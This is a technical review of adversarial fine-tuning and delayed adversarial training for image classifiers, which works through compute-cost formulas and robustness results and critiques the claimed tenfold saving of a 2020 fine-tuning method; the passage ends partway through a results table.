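# Adversarial fine-tuning of standard checkpoints: how much compute it saves and how much robustness it gives

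## Adversarial training, its cost, and three ways to start from standard weights

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input that would otherwise cause wrong answers. The training program makes such changes itself and trains the network on the altered inputs. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, still count it among the most reliable defences against this kind of attack. It is slow because the program has to search for harmful changes to every batch of data before the network can learn from them. Adversarial fine-tuning is a proposed shortcut that starts from a standard checkpoint, meaning saved weights from ordinary training on unmodified examples, and adds a short period of adversarial training. How much compute this saves depends on whether someone else has already trained the checkpoint and on how long the full adversarial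 run would have needed to be.

Most of the research concerns images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, assigned to an image by adding an imperceptibly small pattern to it (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Croce and Hein define the term formally in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). If a classifier correctly puts an image $x$ in class $c$, then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if $z$ is a valid image, the classifier puts $z$ in a class other than $c$, and the distance between $x$ and $z$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

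The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far an attacker can change an image. Distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel value (written $\ell_\infty$), so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to 8 levels out of 255. The budget has to be small to be meaningful, because an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

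### The objective and one training step

Standard training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ measures how wrong the network's output is for an input $x$ with label $y$. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

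The inner maximum is an attack that finds, for fixed weights, the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training on the inputs the attack produces. If the whole expression came close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network, which is a much stronger property than resistance to one known attack.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, write out the training loop, and one update of the weights goes like this:

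1. Take a batch of images and set $\delta$ to zero, or to random values inside the budget.
2. Run the network forward on $x+\delta$, compute the loss, and run backward to get its gradient with respect to $\delta$. The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right)$.
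4. Clip $\delta$ back to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken $K$ steps.
6. Run the network forward and backward once more on the final $x+\delta$, this time for the gradient with respect to the weights, and update them.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each with a budget of 8. Seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14 levels, so clipping is needed to keep the change within the budget.

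Step 6 treats the attacked images as ordinary training data, which does not obviously reduce the outer objective. Danskin's theorem shows that it does when the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough, but Mądry and colleagues admit that neither condition holds here. They rely on empirical evidence instead. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A much worse perturbation could still exist that gradient methods did not find.

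The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step version. It computes one gradient at the unmodified image and uses the whole budget in one step, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$. This step is optimal if the loss is linear within the budget, but poor if the loss curves. For years researchers dismissed the use of FGSM in training. Wong and colleagues revived it by starting from a random $\delta$ and taking a step of 10/255 under a budget of 8/255. Their network classified 46.06% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack. Training with FGSM can therefore work, but only within rather narrow settings. Accuracy under attack was 0.00% with a zero start and a step of 8/255, and also with a random start and a step of 16/255.

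### Accuracy under attack, and two ways to lose it

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, and the figure means little unless the attack and the budget are stated. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at the same budget was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Each of these robust accuracies is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the worst permitted change to each input.

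Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to stop researchers from choosing a convenient attack. It is a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error; and Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. The Mądry model dropped only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. A robust accuracy that rests on PGD alone therefore needs to be adjusted downward, by an amount nobody can know before running the stronger test.

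Training for longer can also make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this robust overfitting: accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint from the peak, was the most effective remedy. A ten-epoch adversarial phase has little time to overfit. Comparing it with the last checkpoint of a long run therefore overstates the benefit of fine-tuning by about eight points, because early stopping would have given the long run the same gain.

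Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure that occurs mainly in single-step training. Wong and colleagues named it after seeing robust accuracy under PGD suddenly fall to zero. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also distinguishes this sudden collapse from the gradual decline of robust overfitting. *SORA* (2026) adds that accuracy under FGSM rises sharply while accuracy under multi-step attacks disappears, which makes the collapse hard to notice.

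*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the closest look so far at this failure. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Retraining with checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the collapse took only 75 batches. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. By then the single-step attack was harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images, and its clean accuracy rose. Random starts, adaptive step sizes and extra penalty terms all reduce the risk, but anyone who uses a single-step attack to save time still has to check for collapse with a stronger attack.

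### Counting the cost

One weight update in standard training takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A $K$-step attack adds $K$ more pairs of passes, so an adversarial update takes $K+1$ pairs. Let $r$ be the time of one adversarial epoch divided by the time of one standard epoch. Then $r$ is at most about $K+1$. It tends to be lower in practice because loading the data and applying the weight update take the same time in both kinds of epoch. With a ten-step attack, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) measured $r$ between six and seven in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*.

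The count agrees reasonably well with measured epoch times. It gives $r = 2$ for FGSM, which is also Wong and colleagues' figure, and $r = 8$ for seven-step PGD, so a PGD epoch should take four times as long as an FGSM epoch. On Wong and colleagues' hardware, a PGD epoch took 104.94 seconds and an FGSM epoch took 25.36 seconds, a ratio of 4.1.

Now take one standard epoch as the unit of cost. Adversarial training from scratch for $N$ epochs costs $rN$. Standard training for $S$ epochs followed by adversarial training for $A$ epochs costs $S + rA$. The speed-up is

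$$\frac{rN}{S + rA}$$

and if the standard checkpoint already exists, $S$ counts as zero and the speed-up is simply $N/A$. The cost ratio has dropped out. A free checkpoint with a tenth as many adversarial epochs gives a tenfold speed-up whatever the attack.

An invented example shows how much the speed-up depends on $S$. Let $r = 8$, $N = 200$, $A = 10$ and $S = 200$. Adversarial training from scratch takes 1,600 units of compute. Fine-tuning takes 80 units if we don't count the compute used to train the checkpoint, which is 20 times faster, and 280 if we do, which is about 5.7 times faster. The final weights and their robustness are the same either way. When we count the checkpoint's training, shortening the adversarial phase can't raise the speed-up above $rN/S$, which is 8 here.

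Which count is appropriate depends on where the checkpoint comes from. Someone who downloads a public classifier spends no compute on standard training, while someone who trains a standard network only to fine-tune it spends the full amount. If five robust models are made from one checkpoint, say for five different budgets, each model's share of the standard training is 40 units, and the speed-up per model is about 13.

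The choice of $N$ is at least as questionable. Wong and colleagues trained from random weights with seven-step PGD, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, and they reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in only ten epochs. A longer run of 69 minutes, about 40 epochs at their pace, reached 50.69%. With $N = 40$, the speed-up in the example falls from 20 to 4 if the checkpoint already exists, and it is only 1.14 if the compute used to train the checkpoint is counted.

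Some researchers keep the total length of the run fixed and make only its first part standard. If a fraction $f$ of the $N$ epochs is standard, the run costs $fN + r(1-f)N$. Dividing by $rN$ and subtracting from one gives the share of the cost saved:

$$1 - \left(\frac{f}{r} + 1 - f\right) = f\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

If half the epochs use standard training and $r = 8$, the saving is about 44%, which makes the run 1.8 times faster. With a single-step attack and $r = 2$, the same split saves only 25%, because each standard epoch avoids less attack computation.

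Adversarial training with attacks that take little compute has also become effective, so fine-tuning a standard checkpoint should be compared with it as well as with plain PGD training. Pan and Yao trained the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with more than twenty methods. Multi-step PGD with weight averaging took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. LIET, a single-step method that doesn't need a standard checkpoint, reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds, or 37% of the time.

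### Three practices that share a name

Researchers use "adversarial fine-tuning" and similar phrases for procedures that differ in what they start from and in what they ask of the network.

In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 standard epochs, until it converged, and then for ten more epochs on PGD examples made from the same images. They claim that this reduces compute about tenfold. The method is short fine-tuning of a converged checkpoint on the same data, with the same classes and output layer. It takes $S + rA$ compute, or $rA$ if a checkpoint is already available, as in their experiments on the much larger ImageNet dataset, which started from a public network.

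Delayed adversarial training, Gupta and colleagues' method, is a single run that starts from random weights with standard training and changes to adversarial training at a chosen epoch, the switch point. It uses no finished checkpoint, and the fixed-length formula applies. Gupta and colleagues say that a fully converged standard model cannot serve as the first phase, because accuracy on both clean and attacked images suffered when they switched after the learning rate had dropped. This may well be compatible with Jeddi and colleagues' results, despite the apparent conflict, because a separate fine-tuning run can raise the learning rate again, as Jeddi and colleagues' schedule does.

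The third practice also changes the task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) took networks that others had pretrained on large general datasets, replaced the output layer with a randomly initialized one, and trained all the layers adversarially on a different dataset, such as aircraft types or bird species. The network has to learn new classes and become robust at the same time. The user doesn't do the pretraining, so the compute required is $rA$. The natural comparison is with standard fine-tuning of the same network, mainly to see how much clean accuracy the adversarial version loses.

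All three methods begin the adversarial phase with weights that have little or no robustness. In Jeddi and colleagues' comparison, a standard wide residual network with 95.01% clean accuracy scored 0.00% under PGD. A robust checkpoint, by contrast, has already been through adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues note that most earlier work on robust fine-tuning assumed such a checkpoint, although nearly all the widely used public models are non-robust and robust pretraining is uncommon and takes a lot of compute. Experiments that begin from a robust checkpoint test whether robustness survives further training, so they cannot show that a short adversarial phase creates it. The compute count also differs, because a robust checkpoint trained for 200 adversarial epochs at $r = 8$ has used 1,600 units before fine-tuning starts, as much as the entire from-scratch run in the example above.

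## The ten-epoch result of 2020 and its claim of a tenfold saving

Jeddi and colleagues base their claim of a tenfold saving on experiments with three image datasets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has similar small images in 100 classes, they fine-tuned a 28-layer wide residual network (WRN-28-10). For ImageNet, which has more than a million larger images in 1,000 classes, they fine-tuned a public ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. The learning rate rose at first and then dropped quickly over the ten adversarial epochs. They tested the networks against twenty-step PGD and mainly compared their method with PGD training from scratch.

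| Dataset and test budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD from scratch | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 min |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 88.15% | 51.7% | 486 min |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | PGD from scratch | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 min |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 68.15% | 23.29% | 486 min |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | PGD from scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 h |
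| ImageNet, 2/255 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 h |

CIFAR-10 gives the most favourable result, with a gain of nearly six points in robust accuracy and about one point in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the gain in robust accuracy is 2.8 points over a from-scratch network of the same design, but only 0.8 over a slightly deeper one that reached 22.5%. On ImageNet the fine-tuned network was two points less robust than the baseline and 1.5 points more accurate on clean images.

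A larger budget during fine-tuning bought more robustness on CIFAR-100. With training perturbations of up to 10/255 and the test still at 8/255, robust accuracy rose to 25.12% and clean accuracy fell to 66.57%. (The preprint has 100/255 in its table, a misprint that Jeddi and colleagues corrected in a workshop version of 2021.)

They also fine-tuned checkpoints trained on more data. For CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 images, labeled by a semi-supervised method, to the standard phase only, and then fine-tuned on the original dataset. Robust accuracy rose from 51.7% to 52.8%, and clean accuracy barely changed. The effect was much larger on ImageNet. ResNet50-SWSL, a ResNet-50 that other researchers had pretrained on roughly a billion images, reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy after the same 32 hours, 5 and 7.5 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50.

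The ImageNet run is probably the paper's best argument for the method, because hardly anyone has the compute to repeat pretraining on that scale with adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 run is less convincing. Jeddi and colleagues call adversarial training on the enlarged dataset highly impractical, but Rice and colleagues had already done it with 500,000 extra images of the same kind and a smaller network. Their best checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 59.8%, seven points above the fine-tuned model.

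### Who pays for the checkpoint

Dividing 5,418 minutes by 486 gives a speed-up of 11. This leaves out the 200 standard epochs, which Jeddi and colleagues ran only to have a network to fine-tune. They list 780 minutes for standard training of a similar network on CIFAR-10. Adding this brings the whole procedure to 1,266 minutes and lowers the speed-up to 4.3. On CIFAR-100, where they give about 750 minutes for the standard phase, the speed-up drops from about 10 to about 4.

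For ImageNet, no checkpoint had to be trained, so nothing needs to be added to the 32 hours of fine-tuning, and the speed-up is 280/32, or nearly nine. The claimed saving of 8 to 10 times therefore holds up best on ImageNet, where fine-tuning reduced robustness. On the two datasets where fine-tuning increased robustness, the saving is closer to fourfold for anyone who has to train the checkpoint. Jeddi and colleagues do not make this distinction.

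It matters even more in their comparison with a faster method, "free" adversarial training. A backward pass through a network can yield two gradients, one for the weights and one for the input image. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both, so each pass updates the weights and the perturbation together. They train on each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation builds up, and cut the number of epochs by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, the run takes 785 minutes, about as long as standard training, and reaches 85.96% clean and 46.82% robust accuracy.

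Jeddi and colleagues describe fine-tuning as roughly twice as fast as free training. The actual ratio is 1.6, and that excludes the time needed to train the standard checkpoint. With that time included, fine-tuning takes 1.6 times as long as free training, which starts from random weights. Fine-tuning still has better accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, free training reached 25.88% robust accuracy, more than either fine-tuned model, but its clean accuracy of 62.13% was clearly lower than theirs.

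### Times from different machines

Jeddi and colleagues evidently took the accuracies and times of their CIFAR-10 baselines from Shafahi and colleagues, since the figures for standard, PGD and free training match to the last digit. Researchers often reuse published accuracies with little harm, but reusing published times is riskier because they depend on the hardware and the code.

The time per epoch suggests that something did differ. Wong and colleagues count 205 epochs in the original PGD recipe, so 5,418 minutes is 26 minutes an epoch. Ten epochs of fine-tuning took 486 minutes, or 48.6 minutes an epoch, on a slightly shallower network. The CIFAR-100 figures show a similar gap on the same network. If the 5,000-minute PGD run on WRN-28-10 lasted about 200 epochs, each took 25 minutes, and ten epochs of fine-tuning should have taken about 250 minutes rather than 486.

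A slower machine or a training attack with more steps would explain this mismatch, but Jeddi and colleagues state neither their hardware nor the number of attack steps in training. Either way, the mismatch understates the speed-up from their own method. If an adversarial epoch took equally long in both runs, the speed-up would be 205/10, or about 20, excluding the time to train the checkpoint. Including that time, using the time ratio of 6.9 (5,418 to 780 minutes), it would be about 5.3 instead of 4.3.

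The 280 hours for ImageNet are harder to check. Shafahi and colleagues trained no PGD model at a budget of 2/255 on that dataset. Their closest run used two-step PGD at 4/255 and took 10,435 minutes, or 174 hours, on a workstation with four graphics processors. Training against a more thorough attack could well take 280 hours, but without knowing how many steps and processors were used, we can treat the ninefold speed-up on ImageNet only as a rough indication.

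The same question applies to other ImageNet times. Wong and colleagues used single-step training and half-precision arithmetic to reach 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours, slightly more than the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and in less than half the time. They used four graphics processors, but the 32 hours of fine-tuning may have run on a different number. Clean accuracy is easier to compare, at 60.9% for the single-step model and 69.5% for the fine-tuned one. That 8.6-point difference could easily matter more than training time to a user who already has an ordinary ImageNet classifier and cares about unmodified images.

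### Faster training from random weights

The 205-epoch PGD run is a weak baseline, and Jeddi and colleagues list better ones. They write that the faster methods give up some accuracy and robustness, but their CIFAR-10 table supports this only for clean accuracy. All four fast methods in the table match or exceed the PGD baseline's robust accuracy, and one of them, ATTA, comes within a point of fine-tuning in 134 minutes.

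ATTA, introduced by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, saves attack steps by storing the perturbation for every training image and starting the next epoch's attack from it. The network changes little between epochs, so a perturbation that fooled it in the previous epoch usually still works. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch accumulated over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh twelve-step attack. Training code usually shifts and flips images at random, so the stored perturbation has to be realigned with the original image; without this correction, robust accuracy fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. The method also discards all stored perturbations every ten epochs, since those from early training soon become useless.

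For CIFAR-10, Jeddi and colleagues took only the one-step version from that paper. The versions with more steps are slower and more robust:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeddi and colleagues, fine-tuning | WRN-28-10 | 88.15% | 51.7% | 486, or 1,266 with the checkpoint |
| Zheng and colleagues, one step | WRN-34-10 | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 |
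| Zheng and colleagues, three steps | WRN-34-10 | 85.44% | 52.56% | 267 |
| Zheng and colleagues, ten steps | WRN-34-10 | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 |
| Wong and colleagues, single-step | ResNet-18 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| Wong and colleagues, shortened PGD | ResNet-18 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The two ResNet-18 models were tested against a stronger attack, with 50 steps and ten random restarts, while the others were tested against twenty-step PGD. ResNet-18 is also much smaller than the wide networks. Fine-tuning has the highest clean accuracy in the table by more than two points, but not the highest robust accuracy. It also takes longer than most of the other runs, even without counting the time to train the checkpoint.

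The machines differ here too, but Zheng and colleagues report enough timings to estimate how long fine-tuning would take on theirs, a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Forty epochs with a ten-step attack took 690 minutes, or about 17 minutes an epoch. Ten epochs of PGD fine-tuning would take about 170 minutes, roughly a third of the time Jeddi and colleagues report. Adding the 55 minutes that standard training took on the same card brings the total to around 230 minutes.

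That would make fine-tuning nearly nine times faster than the 2,027-minute PGD baseline on that card, even counting the time to train the checkpoint. This speedup is much larger than 4.3 mainly because the standard phase is much shorter than 200 epochs. Jeddi and colleagues did not test whether a checkpoint from such a short run works as well. Even if it does, one-step ATTA takes less time than the whole procedure, and three-step ATTA takes only slightly longer and is slightly more robust. On equal hardware, fine-tuning looks competitive with the fast methods of its time, with neither clearly ahead.

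Training for fewer epochs also saves time. To find out how few are enough, Wong and colleagues plotted final robust accuracy against the length of the run. Each point is the average of three complete runs, in which the learning rate rises and falls over the full length of the run. The ten-epoch point therefore shows what a network can reach when the whole schedule is designed for ten epochs, not what it reaches when a longer run is interrupted after ten. Single-step training needed fifteen epochs to reach the 45% robust accuracy that PGD training reached in ten.

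The ten PGD epochs took 17.5 minutes. The original recipe took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware and reached 45.8%. Training for fewer epochs accounts for about a factor of 20 in the speedup, and the smaller network and half-precision arithmetic account for another factor of 14. Fine-tuning offers the same twentyfold saving in adversarial epochs, but this run achieved it without a checkpoint.

Fine-tuning saves no time compared with a ten-epoch run from random weights, so it is only better if it gives higher accuracy. Jeddi and colleagues did not run the experiment needed to test this, which is to train WRN-28-10 adversarially for ten epochs from random weights, with a suitable schedule, and compare it with the fine-tuned network. Their 51.7% accuracy is 6.7 points above the 45% of Wong and colleagues, but Jeddi and colleagues used a larger network and a weaker test attack.

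Other results show roughly how much these differences matter. Rice and colleagues found that the best checkpoint of a WRN-28-10 was 3.5 points more robust than that of a ResNet-18. In Shafahi and colleagues' tests, ten restarts lowered the robust accuracy of free training by half a point. Subtracting both leaves about three points that could be due to the standard checkpoint. This estimate is crude because the optimizers and schedules also differ, but it suggests that starting from standard weights helps in a very short adversarial run, though by less than the published tables imply.

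### The same network, stopped at its peak

Jeddi and colleagues attribute their gain over PGD training to reduced robust overfitting, so the fair comparison is with a long PGD training run stopped at its best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues had already trained such a network with the same architecture, WRN-28-10, and tested it at the same perturbation budget. Its robust accuracy was 57.7% under a twenty-step PGD attack, six points above the fine-tuned network. Their own, slightly stronger version of the attack gave 56.8%, which is still five points higher.

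Fine-tuning's advantage over PGD training on CIFAR-10 was also about six points, so early stopping alone is enough to turn a clear win for fine-tuning into an equally clear loss. The result is consistent with the idea that short runs avoid overfitting, but it shows that ten epochs from a standard checkpoint fell well short of the attainable robustness.

The same seems to be true on CIFAR-100. Rice and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 28.1% for the best checkpoint and 21.4% at the end of training. The PGD baselines that Jeddi and colleagues used, at 20.5% and 22.5%, are close to the end-of-training figure, and both fine-tuned models fall between the two figures from Rice and colleagues.

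Early stopping raises a question of fairness because Rice and colleagues used the test set to pick the best checkpoint. To check how much this had helped, they set aside 1,000 training images and used those instead to choose the stopping point for a ResNet-18. Robust accuracy fell only from 53.3% to 53.1%.

A run that stops at the peak, soon after epoch 100, is also about half as long as the full run. Fine-tuning is ten times faster than those roughly 100 adversarial epochs if the checkpoint's training isn't counted, and about 2.6 times faster if it is, using the same compute ratio of 6.9. The user would also lose five or six points of robust accuracy, whereas the claim was a tenfold saving with a gain in robustness.

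### One test attack

Jeddi and colleagues tested only with PGD because they concluded that a network that resists PGD resists every other attack. They base this on Mądry and colleagues, whom they take to have shown that no other gradient-based attack does better. They call resistance to PGD certified robustness, but certification requires a proof, and a failed PGD attack doesn't prove that every other attack would fail. AutoAttack also lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own network by three points.

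There is no particular reason to suspect that the fine-tuned networks are fragile, because their last ten epochs were ordinary PGD training, and networks trained that way tend to lose only a few points under stronger attacks. But the loss varies from network to network. When Zheng and colleagues raised the number of test steps from 20 to 100, their ten-step PGD model lost 0.3 points and their ten-step ATTA model lost 1.7. The fine-tuned network leads one-step ATTA by only 0.74 points, which is too little to tell which of the two is more robust.

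The published comparisons also mix results from different attacks. In Jeddi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, the figure for single-step training comes from a 50-step attack with restarts, while figures in the same column come from twenty-step attacks. Their ImageNet figure for ATTA, 44.5%, corresponds to a ten-step attack. Under 50 steps that network fell to 43.57%, so most of its apparent lead over the fine-tuned ResNet-50 may come from the weaker attack. Running AutoAttack on all the models would remove this doubt, but Jeddi and colleagues published no such test in either the preprint or the workshop version.

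### Earlier attempts to harden a trained network

Jeddi and colleagues claim that, to their knowledge, they are the first to make any pretrained network more robust without adversarial training from scratch. Several groups had already done this or come close.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained the Inception v3 network on ImageNet for about 150,000 updates, using only clean images for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000. After that, half of every batch was adversarial. The delay changed final clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. Longer delays lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to four points, while a delay of 10,000 updates made no significant difference. They settled on 10,000 because many experiments could then start from one partly trained network, a reason similar to the later argument for fine-tuning.

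This was delayed adversarial training rather than fine-tuning, since even the longest delay covered only about a quarter of the run. It also provides little evidence about robustness in the sense used here, because Kurakin and colleagues trained with single-step attacks. Their network correctly classified about 74% of single-step adversarial images, but only 3% under an iterative attack with a budget of 8 levels. Delaying adversarial training might reduce robustness to PGD even if it does no harm against weaker attacks.

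Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, came closer to the claim. Their method adds a penalty on how strongly a network's outputs react to small changes in its input. They applied it in a second phase, after ordinary training, and pointed out that this phase could make an existing network more robust with little extra computation. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adding the penalty in the second phase gave slightly better clean accuracy than using it from the start (98.44% against 98.35%).

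Later that year, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, fine-tuned networks with a penalty on the curvature of the loss around each training image. Where the loss is nearly linear, a small change to the image can't raise it suddenly. Accuracy under attack rose during fine-tuning as the curvature fell. A comparison network, trained with what they already called adversarial fine-tuning, ended up with very similar curvature.

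Jeddi and colleagues' claim to be first is not true as worded. They added a specific recipe, ten epochs of PGD with a learning rate designed for it, and reported its accuracies and times on three datasets, including ImageNet. They repeat the claim, accuracies and times in the workshop version. That version is shorter and gives the learning rate as a formula, which makes the recipe easier to reproduce, but it still doesn't name the hardware or compare the recipe with an early-stopped run.

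## How long to train normally before switching to adversarial examples

Kurakin and colleagues trained normally for at most about a quarter of a run before introducing adversarial examples. Gupta and colleagues used standard training for more than half of the epochs on CIFAR-10. This cut the training time of their largest network nearly in half, and robust accuracy was equal or higher in every full-length comparison. Later researchers tried the same idea with other networks and, in some cases, stronger attacks. Their results ranged from a slight gain to a loss of several points.

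### Are early adversarial examples worth making?

PGD searches for changes to an image that fool the current network. Early in training the weights are still close to random, so the attack produces images that fool a network very unlike the final one. Gupta and colleagues suspected that the final network gains little from these images. They trained WRN-28-10 adversarially from random weights with a ten-step attack and saved the weights from earlier epochs. They then used each set of saved weights to generate adversarial versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, and tested the finished network on them.

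The finished network classified adversarial images made with its early-epoch weights almost as accurately as unmodified images. It was less accurate on images made with later weights, and accuracy fell sharply for those made with weights from after the first learning-rate cut, which followed epoch 100. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

This is suggestive, but adversarial examples nearly always lose strength when they pass from one network to another. One of Gupta and colleagues' robust networks classified 87.9% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 49.7% when they attacked it directly, but only to 69.4% when they made the adversarial examples on a separate, fully trained robust network, so the transferred attack was about half as effective. Examples made from early weights would therefore look weak when tested on the final network, even if training on them had been useful. The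 only way to find out whether they were useful is to train without them and compare the results.

### The algorithm and its automatic switch

Delayed adversarial training changes very little in the ordinary training program. In its simplest form the user picks a switch point $S$, and the program starts replacing each batch with PGD examples after epoch $S$. Gupta and colleagues also propose a version that finds $S$ during the run:

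1. Start from random weights and set $S = N$, the total number of epochs, so that no attack takes place yet.
2. Train for one epoch on unmodified images and record the training loss $L_i$.
3. Compare $L_i$ with the average loss of the previous $W$ epochs. If the two differ by no more than $D$ per cent, set $S = i$.
4. From the next epoch onward, replace every batch with PGD examples made from the current weights, and continue to epoch $N$.

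Written out, the condition in step 3 is

$$\left|L_i - \bar{L}\right| \le \frac{D}{100}\,\bar{L}, \qquad \bar{L} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W} L_{i-j}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $D = 5$ and $W = 5$. If the previous five losses average 0.24 and the new loss is 0.19, the gap is about 21%, so standard training continues. If they average 0.149 and the new loss is 0.146, the gap is about 2%, so the next epoch is adversarial.

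Gupta and colleagues chose this signal because the loss of a standard run levels off at about the epoch where the old adversarial examples started to become effective in their first experiment. The rule doesn't measure robustness, and it must trigger before the first cut in the learning rate. For setting $S$ by hand, they suggest an epoch after clean test accuracy has levelled off and before that cut.

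The method is presented as needing no extensive hyperparameter search, but $D$ and $W$ were tuned by experiment. Someone with a new dataset may need a few trial runs to set them, and the published time savings don't account for those runs.

### What happens after the switch

Gupta and colleagues tested how much the choice of $S$ matters by training WRN-28-10 for 155 epochs, switching to adversarial examples at epoch 55, 65, 75, 85, 102 or 120. They also trained it once with adversarial examples throughout. In each delayed run, robust accuracy stayed near 0% until the switch, then climbed much faster than it had at the start of the fully adversarial run. The four runs that switched before the learning rate fell at epoch 100 all ended with better accuracy than the fully adversarial run. The two that switched later did worse.

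The training loss jumps sharply at the switch to adversarial examples and then falls gradually. After the learning rate cut at epoch 100, the training loss and the robust accuracy on test images are both higher than in the fully adversarial run. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign of less overfitting to the training images, which seems right.

Newer experiments confirm the quick rise. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues switched after 20 of 100 epochs, and most of the robustness appeared by epoch 25. A small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, needed about ten epochs. Unlike their other networks, it started from public pretrained weights. *TAET* (2025), an earlier paper by Wang and others, uses 40 standard epochs on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Accuracy under PGD was nearly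 zero until the switch, then rose above that of the same method without a standard phase and settled around 36%.

This speed helps explain how Jeddi and colleagues got a usable network from ten adversarial epochs. The network may still gain robustness after five or ten epochs, though, because in Gupta and colleagues' runs a good part of the final robustness came only when they cut the learning rate.

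### The original results

Gupta and colleagues compared fully adversarial training with delayed adversarial training on three datasets. Each table cell gives the fully adversarial run first and the delayed run second. Robust accuracy is accuracy under ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, except on MNIST, where the attack took 40 steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

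| Network and dataset | Hours | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 → 7.8 | 48.5% → 49.7% | 86.8% → 87.9% |
| the same, stopped early | 10.9 → 4.1 | 49.2% → 53.6% | 87.1% → 87.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 6.8 → 3.7 | 41.0% → 41.1% | 75.2% → 74.4% |
| the same, stopped early | 5.0 → 1.8 | 42.3% → 41.6% | 73.2% → 72.2% |
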